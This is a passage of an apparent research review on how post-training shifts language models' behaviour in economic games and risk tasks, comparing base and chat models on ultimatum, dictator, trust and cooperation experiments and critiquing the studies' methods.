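The only direct evidence that ordinary post-training makes models more cautious is a drop of 2 to 4 points on one questionnaire, in two pairs of small models from 2024. Scores fell in both pairs, so a modest general shift is plausible. But changing the prompt alone moves the chat models' scores much further, and differences in format could explain some or all of the drop.

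The large shifts that Ouyang and colleagues found are real changes in behaviour, and they matter to anyone who fine-tunes a model and then uses it for financial decisions. But they are better evidence that a small amount of training can disturb choices about money than they are that ethics leads to caution. The survey also includes Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, the successor to v0.1, the model they studied most closely. Compared with v0.1, it staked about half as much in the bet and put slightly less in the index fund, but it rated itself more willing to take risks and chose slightly riskier gambles on the menu. Testing it on the bet alone would have suggested a large move towards caution.

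## Giving and fairness

Post-training alone does not explain how generous chat models are, although several papers describe them as generous and suggest that post-training made them so. In one experiment with the ultimatum game, six post-trained models' average offers ranged from 8 to 68 percent of the money. Comparing base and chat models on such games could show what post-training contributes, but that evidence is missing.

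### Ultimatum offers from 8 to 68 percent

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose how to split $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. In separate prompts, the researchers asked for the lowest share a responder should accept. They repeated each question at least 50 times and dropped answers that were incomplete or whose amounts didn't add up.

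The table gives averages over all versions. The last column gives the weight a on being behind that would produce each minimum, calculated from the Fehr–Schmidt threshold a/(1 + 2a).

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum accepted | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
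| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' answers into three patterns: selfish, human-like (offers around 40 to 50 percent), and altruistic (offers well above half). GPT-5 mini stays close to the selfish pattern. Most of the other models switch patterns when the prompt changes, so their averages can be misleading.

Llama 3.3 70B's offers, for example, differed sharply depending on whether it played for itself or advised a person, although its figure of 44 percent looks human-like. When it played for itself against another AI, it offered nearly everything. The published regression coefficients correspond to offers of 9 dollars out of 10, and of the whole sum at 100 and 1,000 dollars. When it advised a person in the same position, they correspond to an offer of 1 dollar whatever the sum.

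DeepSeek's model also offered less when advising. It recommended that people facing an AI offer about 10 percent, but it required more than that when it was the AI responder in the same situation. It would therefore have rejected an offer that followed its own advice, and the person would have earned nothing.

Higher stakes lowered the share offered by four of the six models. Gemma offered more as the stakes rose, and GPT-5 mini hardly changed.

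### Offers above half

The Fehr–Schmidt formula never predicts a gift above half. This holds even when the responder can veto the offer, because a Fehr–Schmidt responder always accepts an equal split, which pays them half the money and creates no inequality.

Fear of rejection doesn't explain a selfish proposer's offer of 90 percent well either. A proposer who offers 90 percent keeps at most 10 cents of each dollar, while one who offers an equal split earns, on average, 50 cents times the chance of acceptance. The larger offer earns more only if responders reject equal splits more than 80 percent of the time. People reject only about 16 percent of all offers, including the low ones.

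The proposer could value the other player's money more than its own. If its utility is log(own share) + w × log(other's share), the best offer is w/(1 + w) of the money, so Mistral's average offer of 62 percent implies a w of about 1.65.

Or the proposer could be maximising the chance of a deal instead of the money it brings in. The models' written reasons for their offers support this, since many describe rejection as the main danger. Mistral advised one person to keep 1 dollar and offer 9, to make a payout as likely as possible. A proposer with that aim has no reason to stop at half. An assistant's habit of accommodating others could also lead to offers above half. Araujo and Uhlig caution that written reasons don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer.

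A dictator game, which Araujo and Uhlig didn't run, could separate these two explanations. The other player can't reject the split, so a proposer that makes offers only to avoid rejection would have no reason to give anything, while one that values the other player's money still would.

Some of the largest offers may also come from the answer format. The prompt gives the model a sum "to distribute" between two players, but the answer template asks for an amount to "keep" and an amount to "distribute", where "distribute" means only the responder's share. A model that read "distribute" in the template as it was used in the prompt would keep nothing and distribute everything, as Llama 3.3 70B apparently did with 100 and 1,000 dollars. This doesn't explain why the same model offered 1 dollar when advising a person, or why Mistral spelled out its 9-dollar offer in words. Asking for "the amount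 the other player gets" would be an easy way to test whether the wording matters.

Recent models don't always make very generous offers, even when asked to. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), some proposers were told to be selfless and so should have kept 30 percent or less. Four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so inconsistently, though each condition had only ten simulations.

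### What responders reject

A generous responder should accept almost any offer, while an egalitarian one should reject offers that leave it far behind.

Mistral and Llama 3.2 fit neither description. They make the most generous offers in the table and also set the highest minimums. If Mistral put more weight on the other player's money than on its own, it would have no reason to set a minimum of 47 percent. An a of 7.1 implies a strong aversion to being behind, yet Mistral's average offer leaves it almost 25 points behind.

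The minimums also depend on the role. Llama 3.2 usually demanded at least half, but it accepted very little when playing for itself against another AI. Both models may be giving the conventional answer to each question, such as offering a generous share as proposer and insisting on a fair one as responder. Araujo and Uhlig asked the models only to state a minimum, so the models never had to turn down an actual offer.

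Llama 3.3 70B accepts offers of 10 percent on average, and GPT-5 mini accepts almost any offer. A general dislike of unequal outcomes therefore doesn't explain the larger Llama's high offers.

### Giving with and without a veto

A proposer who fears rejection should give more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten chat models in both games. Stakes ranged from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees, and the models started with either nothing or 493 rupees. The researchers asked each model 150 times per condition.

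| Model | Average ultimatum offer | Gives more when there is a veto |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

(The paper's own summary table has the heading for the last column the wrong way round, but its text is clear.)

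Polachek and colleagues conclude that half the models don't understand the strategic side of the ultimatum game, but the instructions could also explain the result. They come from a 2011 experiment in India that deliberately encouraged low offers, and participants offered only 19 percent on average. The ultimatum version explains twice why a responder should accept any positive amount, then recommends the smallest possible offer. The dictator version recommends the smallest gift but doesn't include that argument. A model strongly influenced by its prompt could therefore offer less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, even if it understood the responder's veto.

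Both prompts also begin by telling the model to respond as if it were human. The study therefore measures how chat models play these games when imitating a person, and they may choose differently as assistants. They don't imitate people very closely. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily reduced the share it offered as the stakes rose, as the people in India did. Most models offered less when they started with some money, but starting money made no significant difference to people's offers.

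DeepSeek-R1 behaved most like the selfish player of game theory. It almost always gave nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was 1 rupee. GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent despite instructions that gave reasons to offer the minimum, while GPT-5 mini offered 8 percent in Araujo and Uhlig's study without such instructions. Einwiller and colleagues point out that dictator-game answers can change with wording and even punctuation, so this gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two models.

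### Estimated inequality aversion

Cook and colleagues used a dictator game in which the recipient can reject the gift, but the dictator then keeps everything, so fear of rejection gives no reason to share. They collected 120 answers from each of ten open-weight models. Some prompts asked the model to advise the dictator (player A). Others asked it to play as the dictator, with the game described in the first or third person. The table gives the gifts implied by their regressions when the model doesn't have to explain its answer.

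| Model | Advises | Plays, first person | Plays, third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
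| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |

Cook and colleagues call these preferences consistent because the size of the pot hardly affected them. But Llama 4 Scout and both Mistral Small models recommended keeping nearly everything as advisers, then gave away around half when they played in the third-person version. This change is large given that the models' parameters stayed the same, and it is in the same direction as the change in Llama 3.3 70B.

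Some models may also have confused the dictator game with the ultimatum game. Phi 4 defended giving 40 percent by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, but acceptance does not affect the dictator's payoff in this version.

The researchers then fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula with added random noise. They couldn't estimate Gemma 3 because it always gave zero. They report that every model they could estimate except Llama 4 Maverick showed more aversion to inequality than people do. In these models, the weight b on being ahead ranges from about 1.5 to 3.7 when converted from logarithms. The human benchmark they cite is between 0.4 and 0.5 for both weights.

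Taken literally, a b above 1 means that a player who is ahead would give up a dollar to shrink the gap, even if nobody else received it. The experiment didn't give the models that option.

The data also cannot uniquely determine the formula's three parameters. Raising the share given away increases utility at a rate of 2b − 1 below an equal split and lowers it at a rate of 1 + 2a above one. The probabilities of the different gifts depend only on these two rates divided by the noise scale λ, so the data can determine only two numbers. For OLMo 2, the published estimates are about b = 3.7, a = 1.1 and λ = 0.37, but setting b = 1.5, a = 0 and λ = 0.12 predicts practically the same choices.

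Most of these models favoured equal splits when they played, which requires a b above 0.5, but the results don't show that the models dislike inequality more than people do.

### What can be credited to post-training

Araujo and Uhlig suspect the models are generous because RLHF rewards politeness too much. Cook and colleagues also think socially desirable answers are probably a side effect of alignment training. Polachek and colleagues point to internet text that emphasises fairness, which would make pretraining the source. None of the three teams tested a base model, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

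Searches found no dictator, ultimatum or trust-game results for true base–chat pairs, though some may exist. Shapira and colleagues included bargaining in their comparison of such pairs, but they scored how well each model predicted people's decisions, not how much it gave.

A chat model's generosity is weak evidence about the effect of post-training unless we also know how much its base model gives. Suppose a chat model gives away 46 percent. If its base model gave 20 percent, post-training made it more generous. If the base model gave 46 percent, post-training left its generosity unchanged, and if it gave 60 percent, post-training made it less generous. All three cases are plausible because base models learn from text by people who often share and write a great deal about fairness.

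The spread among chat models is also hard to explain by RLHF alone. Gemma 3 gave nothing in the dictator game and Llama 3.2 offered 68 percent in the ultimatum game, though both are post-trained assistants. These results could come from differences between Google's and Meta's training rather than from post-training in general.

The Phi 4 family offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. All three models are post-trained, and the two reasoning versions had extra training. Cook and colleagues call Phi 4 a base model, but *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Microsoft never released its base version. As advisers, the reasoning versions recommended giving 30 and 35 percent, compared with 52 percent for Phi 4. When the three models played in the third person, they were within 3 points of one another. If the extra training caused the drop, some kinds of post-training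 make models recommend smaller gifts.

Evidence from related tasks also suggests that instruction tuning does not shift all models in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and instruct models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Instruction tuning moved Llama and Qwen towards allowing the personal preference, and DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norm.

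Fine-tuning can increase giving even when it encourages antisocial behavior. In *Social Priors* (2026), models trained to be antisocial and models trained to be prosocial both sent more in a trust game than the original model did when they knew nothing about their partner. A larger gift after post-training therefore doesn't necessarily come from the values in the preference data.

### Inside one generous chat model

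Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal causes of giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker, changing only that word, and asked how much of 100 dollars it would give to a stranger. On average, the model gave 49.1 percent with "generous" in the prompt, 22.1 percent with "selfish", and 46.4 percent with neither word.

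The researchers compared the model's internal activity under the two prompts using sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into many simpler features. They kept 2,048 features, 0.024 percent of the total, that differed in the same direction across nine pairs of prompts with varied wordings and sums. These features were concentrated in the middle layers. Some made words such as "zero" and "minimal" more likely, and others made "split" and "equal" more likely.

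To test whether the features affect giving, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing 328 features that are relatively active on reasoning tasks cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap in giving between the two prompts. Replacing 327 features more active on quick judgements cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of similar size cut it by 0.6 points.

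Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences into a single direction and added it to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. This moved gifts towards an equal split, while subtracting the direction moved them towards zero. The effect carried over to other games. In the trust game, the average amount sent rose from 16.4 percent of the money to 43.2 percent when they added the direction and fell to 2.8 percent when they subtracted it. Answers to three numerical puzzles barely changed, so the direction doesn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

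This is good evidence that the features affect giving, but "altruism" may be the wrong name for what they represent. The generous prompt produced roughly equal splits, so the contrast was between giving half and giving less than half, which can't distinguish generosity from egalitarianism. Adding the direction also raised the minimum offer the model would accept as a responder. That fits egalitarianism, since a more altruistic responder would accept lower offers.

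The unmodified model's behaviour in the trust game is also ambiguous. It gave away 46 percent in the dictator game, where it could get nothing back, but sent only 16 percent in the trust game, where the receiver might return some. If the transfer is tripled, as is usual, an egalitarian sender who expects nothing in return would send 25 percent if the receiver starts with nothing, and nothing if both start with the same amount. A selfish sender who distrusts the receiver would also send little, but selfishness would not easily explain the large gift in the dictator game.

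The main experiments include no base model, so they don't show whether pretraining or post-training produced these features. Running the same test on base Llama 3.1 8B would help answer this. If swapping the features also changed how much the base model gave, post-training wouldn't have created the mechanism, though it might still have changed how much the model gives by default.

### Equal or efficient divisions

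The total payoff in an ordinary dictator game is fixed, so someone who only wants to maximise it has no reason to prefer one division to another. *IDEEA* (2026), a study of steering models through their internal activity, therefore treats minimising the payoff gap and maximising the total as separate traits.

The two aims, equal payoffs and the largest total payoff, conflict when the experimenter multiplies the gift. Suppose the dictator has 100 dollars and the recipient gets 4 dollars for every dollar given. A dictator who only wants equality gives 20 dollars, leaving both with 80, while one who only wants the largest total gives everything. If the recipient gets just 25 cents per dollar, the dictator who wants equality gives 80 dollars, leaving both with 20, and the one who wants the largest total gives nothing.

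Zhang and colleagues found that adding their "generous" direction increased gifts in both versions, including the one where every dollar given destroys 75 cents. The direction therefore doesn't represent a concern for efficiency.

A chooser who divides money between third parties has no payoff of their own at stake. Araujo and Uhlig cite *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) for the finding that models rarely minimise inequality when they allocate resources, whereas people prefer equity. If so, the equal splits in dictator games may be due less to a dislike of inequality than to 50–50 being the obvious answer when someone asks how to share a sum.

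## Cooperation, bargaining and the behaviour people approve of

Researchers have compared base and chat models on bargaining and cooperation, but not on gifts or ultimatum offers. In the largest comparison, Shapira and colleagues found that base models predict people's choices in repeated games much better than chat models do. But predicting people's choices is different from making the same ones, since a model could predict exactly when people reject an offer and still accept every offer itself.

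### Predicting 10,050 decisions

The human data come from four kinds of game. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that may lose value each round, and the person accepts or rejects the other side's proposals. In the persuasion game, a seller describes a product in each of 20 rounds and the person decides whether to buy it. In the negotiation game, the two sides exchange price offers for a single item, and the person can accept, reject or walk away. The matrix games are ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to match choices but prefer different ones. In all four, people played against language models or strategies derived from one, and nobody told them so beforehand.

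The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a decision, recorded the probability it assigned to each choice, and correlated those probabilities with what people did. In each base–chat pair, the model with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor. They also used two datasets without repeated play, one of one-shot games and one of choices between two lotteries, and compared the models' probabilities with the share of people who chose each option.

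| Task | Human data | Base model wins | Chat model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 decisions | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 decisions | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 decisions | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 decisions | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 2,416 games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 1,001 problems | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons in the longer games. The 120 pairs and four games allowed 480 comparisons, but the researchers dropped those where a model put too little probability on valid answers or where neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Without these exclusions, base models still have a large lead, 380 to 100, but the ratio falls from nearly 10 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

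Win counts also don't show the size of the difference. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's median lead in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation and 0.36 in bargaining, but only 0.11 in the repeated matrix games. The best base models reached a correlation of only about 0.45 in bargaining, which leaves roughly 80 percent of the variation unexplained. Some of that is unavoidable because single yes-or-no decisions are noisy.

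Whether chat or base models lead depends on whether there have been earlier rounds. In the first round, chat models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though the last two margins could easily be chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

The base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B illustrate the whole pattern. From base to chat, the correlation fell from 0.45 to −0.03 in bargaining and from 0.41 to −0.15 in the repeated matrix games, but rose from 0.19 to 0.67 on lotteries.

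### Approved behaviour and its rivals

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to raters' preference for answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate. Post-training on those preferences teaches a model how people ought to behave. That helps it predict simple one-off decisions, where people roughly follow the norms, but makes it worse at predicting longer games, where people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges.

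The chat models win on some tasks, so post-training can't simply have damaged them. Clearer instructions didn't remove the base models' lead in bargaining and negotiation either. Base models still won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked what a participant had decided, and 100 to 6 when it told the model to maximise personal gain.

But nobody measured approval, and other explanations fit some of the results at least as well. Researchers could test the approval explanation directly by asking raters which choice they approve of at each decision, then checking whether the chat models' predictions match those ratings more closely than they match people's actual choices.

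The bargaining results are the hardest to reconcile with the paper's explanation. The correlation went from 0.35 in the base model to −0.36 in the chat model for Llama 3 70B, and from 0.32 to −0.31 for Mistral Small 24B. These chat models were more likely to accept offers that people tended to reject. Fair-minded and selfish responders both accept better offers more often, so neither norm obviously produces a negative correlation. The narrowing caused by reward-tilting doesn't easily explain it either, since sharpening probabilities mostly preserves their order. The problem seems to come from something about the later rounds, but it can't be identified from the correlations.

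In persuasion and the matrix games, base models may have an advantage because they are trained to continue patterns and people often repeat themselves. A base model that has seen someone defect four times can predict a fifth defection without understanding why the person defects. This would also explain why the lead appears only after the first round. Scoring a rule that just repeats the person's last choice would show how much of the lead comes from repetition. Repetition can't explain the lead in bargaining or negotiation, where an acceptance ends the game, so every earlier decision was a refusal. And in persuasion, the base models' lead was larger when the seller knew the product's quality (29 to 2) than when the seller didn't (32 to 14), which suggests they also pick up something about the seller's honesty.

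Shapira and colleagues suggest that chat models' gains on the lotteries come from understanding the problem and following instructions, which have little to do with approval. Their detailed results fit this explanation. Among the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters, the base model predicted lottery choices better in 12, the chat model in 2, and 2 were tied to two decimal places. Most of these Qwen base models already had correlations of 0.7 or more. The large gains came in families such as Llama, whose base models did poorly at the task.

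The one-shot result is less certain than its 57-to-14 margin suggests. The paper's appendix lists correlations with human choices for every pair on these games, and none is above about 0.16. The researchers describe a threshold of 0.3 yet report 71 valid pairs, so either the table or the description of the threshold is wrong.

### Rational or fair

"Normative" in the paper's title covers both what a rational player would do and what people approve of. These standards agree in some games, such as those where cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a rational player would defect, but most raters would presumably approve of cooperating.

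For one-shot games, Shapira and colleagues correlated each model's predictions with the Nash equilibrium. The average correlation was 0.41 for chat models and 0.28 for base models, compared with 0.62 for people's own choices. If chat models also lean towards the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, they predict that people will defect, which is the opposite of what they should learn from raters who reward cooperation.

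The pooled correlation doesn't show whether they do, because it covers twelve types of game, including several in which cooperating is the equilibrium. Chat models also predicted people's choices better than base models did within the prisoner's dilemmas, again by 57 to 14, but a win doesn't show whether the base model predicted too much cooperation or too little. Comparing each model's average predicted cooperation rate in these games with the human rate would answer the question.

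Equilibrium is also an odd standard for the one-third of these games that have several equilibria. For those, the researchers used the mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises so that the other is indifferent between their options. Suppose joining a project pays h if the other player joins and nothing otherwise, while staying out always pays 3. A player is indifferent when the other joins with probability 3/h. If h rises from 4 to 6, that probability falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so in equilibrium players join less often when joining is worth more. Most sensible people would join more often. A model whose choices are close to this equilibrium therefore isn't obviously more rational than one whose choices are further from it.

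In bargaining, as in the ultimatum game, a selfish responder would accept a low final offer and a fair-minded one would refuse it. So even if post-training makes models normative, we can't predict how they will respond to low offers without knowing which norm is meant.

### A loss in every domain

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question across a much wider range of behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from 208,021 people, with nearly 26 million responses. The experiments include gambles, economic games, memory tests and judgements about words. Each model's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual response, so lower is better.

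Post-trained models did worse in almost every direct comparison and in every domain. The average gap across experiments, measured as Cohen's d (a difference divided by a standard deviation), was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. By convention, even 0.2 counts as small, so the loss is consistent but slight. The largest losses were in reasoning and language tasks, not in economic games.

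The gap is growing, at least in Alibaba's Qwen models. For instruction-tuned versions, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved at predicting people's behaviour over the same period, so the gap is growing because of post-training.

Overconfidence may contribute to chat models' worse scores, but it isn't the whole cause. The score heavily penalises a model that assigns 99 percent probability to one answer whenever a person chooses another, even if the model's answer is the most common human choice. If overconfidence were the only cause, post-training would leave accuracy unchanged, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model rates most likely. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell in the experiments with discrete choices.

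Binz and colleagues find losses everywhere, while Shapira and colleagues find gains on one-shot games and lotteries, even though both studies use the same collection of one-shot games. Their different measures could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of people choose option A in one problem and 40 percent do in another. A cautious model predicts 55 and 45 percent, and a confident one predicts 99 and 1 percent. Both get the order right, so both correlate perfectly with the human shares, but their average negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better, are 0.68 and 1.85. A confident chat model can do better on correlation and much worse on log-likelihood with the same data.

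The amount of context also differs. A Psych-201 prompt contains a person's entire session, so the prediction of someone's thirtieth gamble is based on a prompt that includes the first twenty-nine. Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery and one-shot game on its own. In their longer games, base models pulled ahead as soon as the prompt included some history, and nearly every response in Psych-201 comes with history. Scoring only the first response in each session would test whether history explains the difference, and the necessary data are public.

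Whether further training makes a model less human-like depends on what the training rewards. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its starting model did on experiments outside its training data, with an average d of 0.28.

### Cooperation in the models' own play

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how models themselves cooperate before and after post-training. It tests seven families of open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters. Each family has a base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a later version after preference training or another form of reinforcement learning. Copies of the same model played one another for 200 rounds, and every model, including the base models, wrote a rationale before choosing.

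In their prisoner's dilemma, each of three players can give up some of their own payoff to benefit the other two. In their public goods game, each unit contributed returns 0.4 to 0.8 units to every player, including the contributor. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices when models could see the last 40 rounds, averaged over the payoffs tested. Where two names appear, the second is the post-trained version.

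| Family | Dilemma: base | Dilemma: instruction-tuned | Dilemma: later version | Public goods: base | Public goods: instruction-tuned | Public goods: later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 96 | 9 | 4 | 99 | 36 | 4 |
| InternLM2 7B | 42 | 31 | 35 | 37 | 39 | 46 |
| Qwen3 8B / Nemotron-Cascade | 1 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 53 | 41 |
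| Llama 3.1 8B / Tülu 3 | 89 | 14 | 6 | 98 | 38 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B / Zephyr | 48 | 27 | 15 | 48 | 54 | 89 |
| Average | 54 | 14 | 10 | 58 | 38 | 37 |

On average, post-training made these models much less cooperative, and most of the drop happened during instruction tuning. This is surprising if post-training teaches models to be cooperative and fair.

The averages are misleading, however. In the public goods game, four of the seven model families contributed more at the end of post-training than at the start, although the rise in OLMo 3 was small. The average fell because three base models had contributed almost everything.

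A model that cooperates almost every time may not have a preference for cooperation. Base SmolLM2 chose the cooperative action at least 99 percent of the time in all five games with two symmetric options, whatever the payoffs. But in another game, where players name an amount and high amounts are cooperative, it named close to the lowest. A model that always picked the option in the same position could produce these results. Base InternLM2 cooperated between 35 and 46 percent of the time in all five games, which is not far from chance.

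The sampling setting also exaggerates strong leanings. Liu, Du and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together reach 80 percent probability, so any action with a probability above 80 percent is always chosen. The transcript then shows an unbroken run of that action, which a base model tends to continue.

Base OLMo 3 and base Qwen3 seem to distinguish between the games. They almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but nearly always joined a shared project that pays off if enough others join. In these two families, post-training changed cooperation in the dilemma by less than 4 points. The large drops occurred in families whose base models cooperated regardless of the payoffs, so the drops could equally reflect a better understanding of the game or less concern for others.

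Post-training made the models more responsive. When the return on a contribution fell from 0.8 to 0.4, contributions in the public goods game fell by about 10 points in the post-trained versions and by 3 in the base models. Showing 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation across six games by 8 points after instruction tuning and by 11 in the later versions, compared with 1 in the base models. Liu, Du and colleagues call this drop the "memory curse" and conclude that post-training amplifies it. InternLM2 is an exception, and the effect is hard to detect in a base model whose cooperation stays at 99 percent.

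Some of this response looks like reciprocity. The researchers told models that the current round was the last and either showed or hid records of earlier play. Keeping the money pays more in the last round whatever happened before, but showing the records still lowered contributions by an average of 16 points in the instruction-tuned models and 12 in the later ones, though the effect varied a lot between families. Shapira and colleagues think post-training suppresses reciprocity and retaliation. These models do react to what others did, but perhaps not as people do.

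The results don't favour either meaning of "normative". Post-training moved the average towards the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma but away from it in the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names an amount. Both are paid on the basis of the lower claim, and the player who made it gets a bonus at the other's expense. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other, and the equilibrium is the lowest claim allowed. On a scale from 0 for the lowest claim to 100 for the highest, base models averaged 40, instruction-tuned models 67 and the later versions 62.

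A model's answer to a single question can also be a poor guide to how it will play over time. In one-off public goods decisions, the later versions contributed 9 points more than the instruction-tuned ones, but this difference disappeared over 200 rounds.

### A response to the word "cooperate"

In some chat models, cooperation depends on what the options are called. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four chat models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. When asked only for an action, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in every round, while Llama 3 8B almost always defected. The constant cooperation stopped when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", and it was also absent from every prisoner's dilemma among 48 randomly generated games with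 neutral wording.

The researchers also measured which action each layer of Llama 3 8B favoured. The first three quarters of the layers leaned towards defecting. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95 percent near the end, but the final layer reduced it to 39 percent. In Llama 3 70B, the probability was 82 percent after the final layer. The researchers could switch the 8B model's choice from defection to cooperation by adjusting a single direction in its internal activity.

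This fits the idea that models favour what people approve of, but in a shallow form, because the model responds to the labels and "cooperate" sounds better than "defect". A chat model that cooperates under these labels may give no weight to the other player's payoff, so a test of cooperation should include neutral labels.

### Training or thinking

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both report that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, cooperate less than other chat models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, models played a public goods game in which they could also join an institution that punishes free-riders at a cost to its members. Some models settled into high cooperation, while cooperation among others collapsed.

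A reasoning model differs from an ordinary one in both its training and its reasoning before each answer, so comparing the two doesn't separate these effects. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed only the reasoning. The table shows approximate cooperation rates, calculated from their measure of distance from equilibrium by assuming that both copies cooperated equally often.

| Model | Answers directly | Reasons step by step | Reasons in a private scratchpad |
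|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 15% | 67% |

Reasoning at answer time can be enough to end cooperation, without further training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that none of the results changed when they removed the prompt's statement that mutual defection is the equilibrium, which a model that reasons could simply have repeated. The private scratchpad reduced cooperation much less than open step-by-step reasoning did, and its results varied widely between runs.

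Training can have the same effect when the answer procedure stays fixed. Liu, Du and colleagues tested DeepSeekMath before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the model wrote a rationale both times. Its contributions to the public good fell from 36 to 4 percent, and its restraint in a game about a shared resource fell from 59 to 22 percent. The result comes from one small model, and a slight change in its first choices could have grown over 200 rounds.

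Reinforcement learning doesn't always lower cooperation. In the Nemotron-Cascade family, a stage that rewarded following instructions raised it again. We therefore can't tell from the 2025 comparisons how much of the gap comes from training and how much from thinking before answering. To separate them, researchers would need to test the same family before and after reasoning training, each time with and without reasoning.

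Reasoning ability may not be the main reason today's models differ in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 percent for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The model's developer explained more of the variation than model size, generation or reasoning capability. The paper attributes this to the companies' training pipelines, which is plausible, but companies also differ in their pretraining data.

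## Training a model towards chosen economic preferences

Three studies tested whether fine-tuning makes chat models cautious or generous even when the examples show reckless or selfish choices. They used the same method to train models towards opposite preferences. The models mostly moved in the direction of the data, but some changes appeared whichever preference was trained.

### Two utility functions and 400 examples

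In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make a self-interested version and a moral version of GPT-4o. They first tested the original model in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice, and in trust and ultimatum games with two options per move. Each game came with six sets of payoffs. The human results come from an experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger with 112 people.

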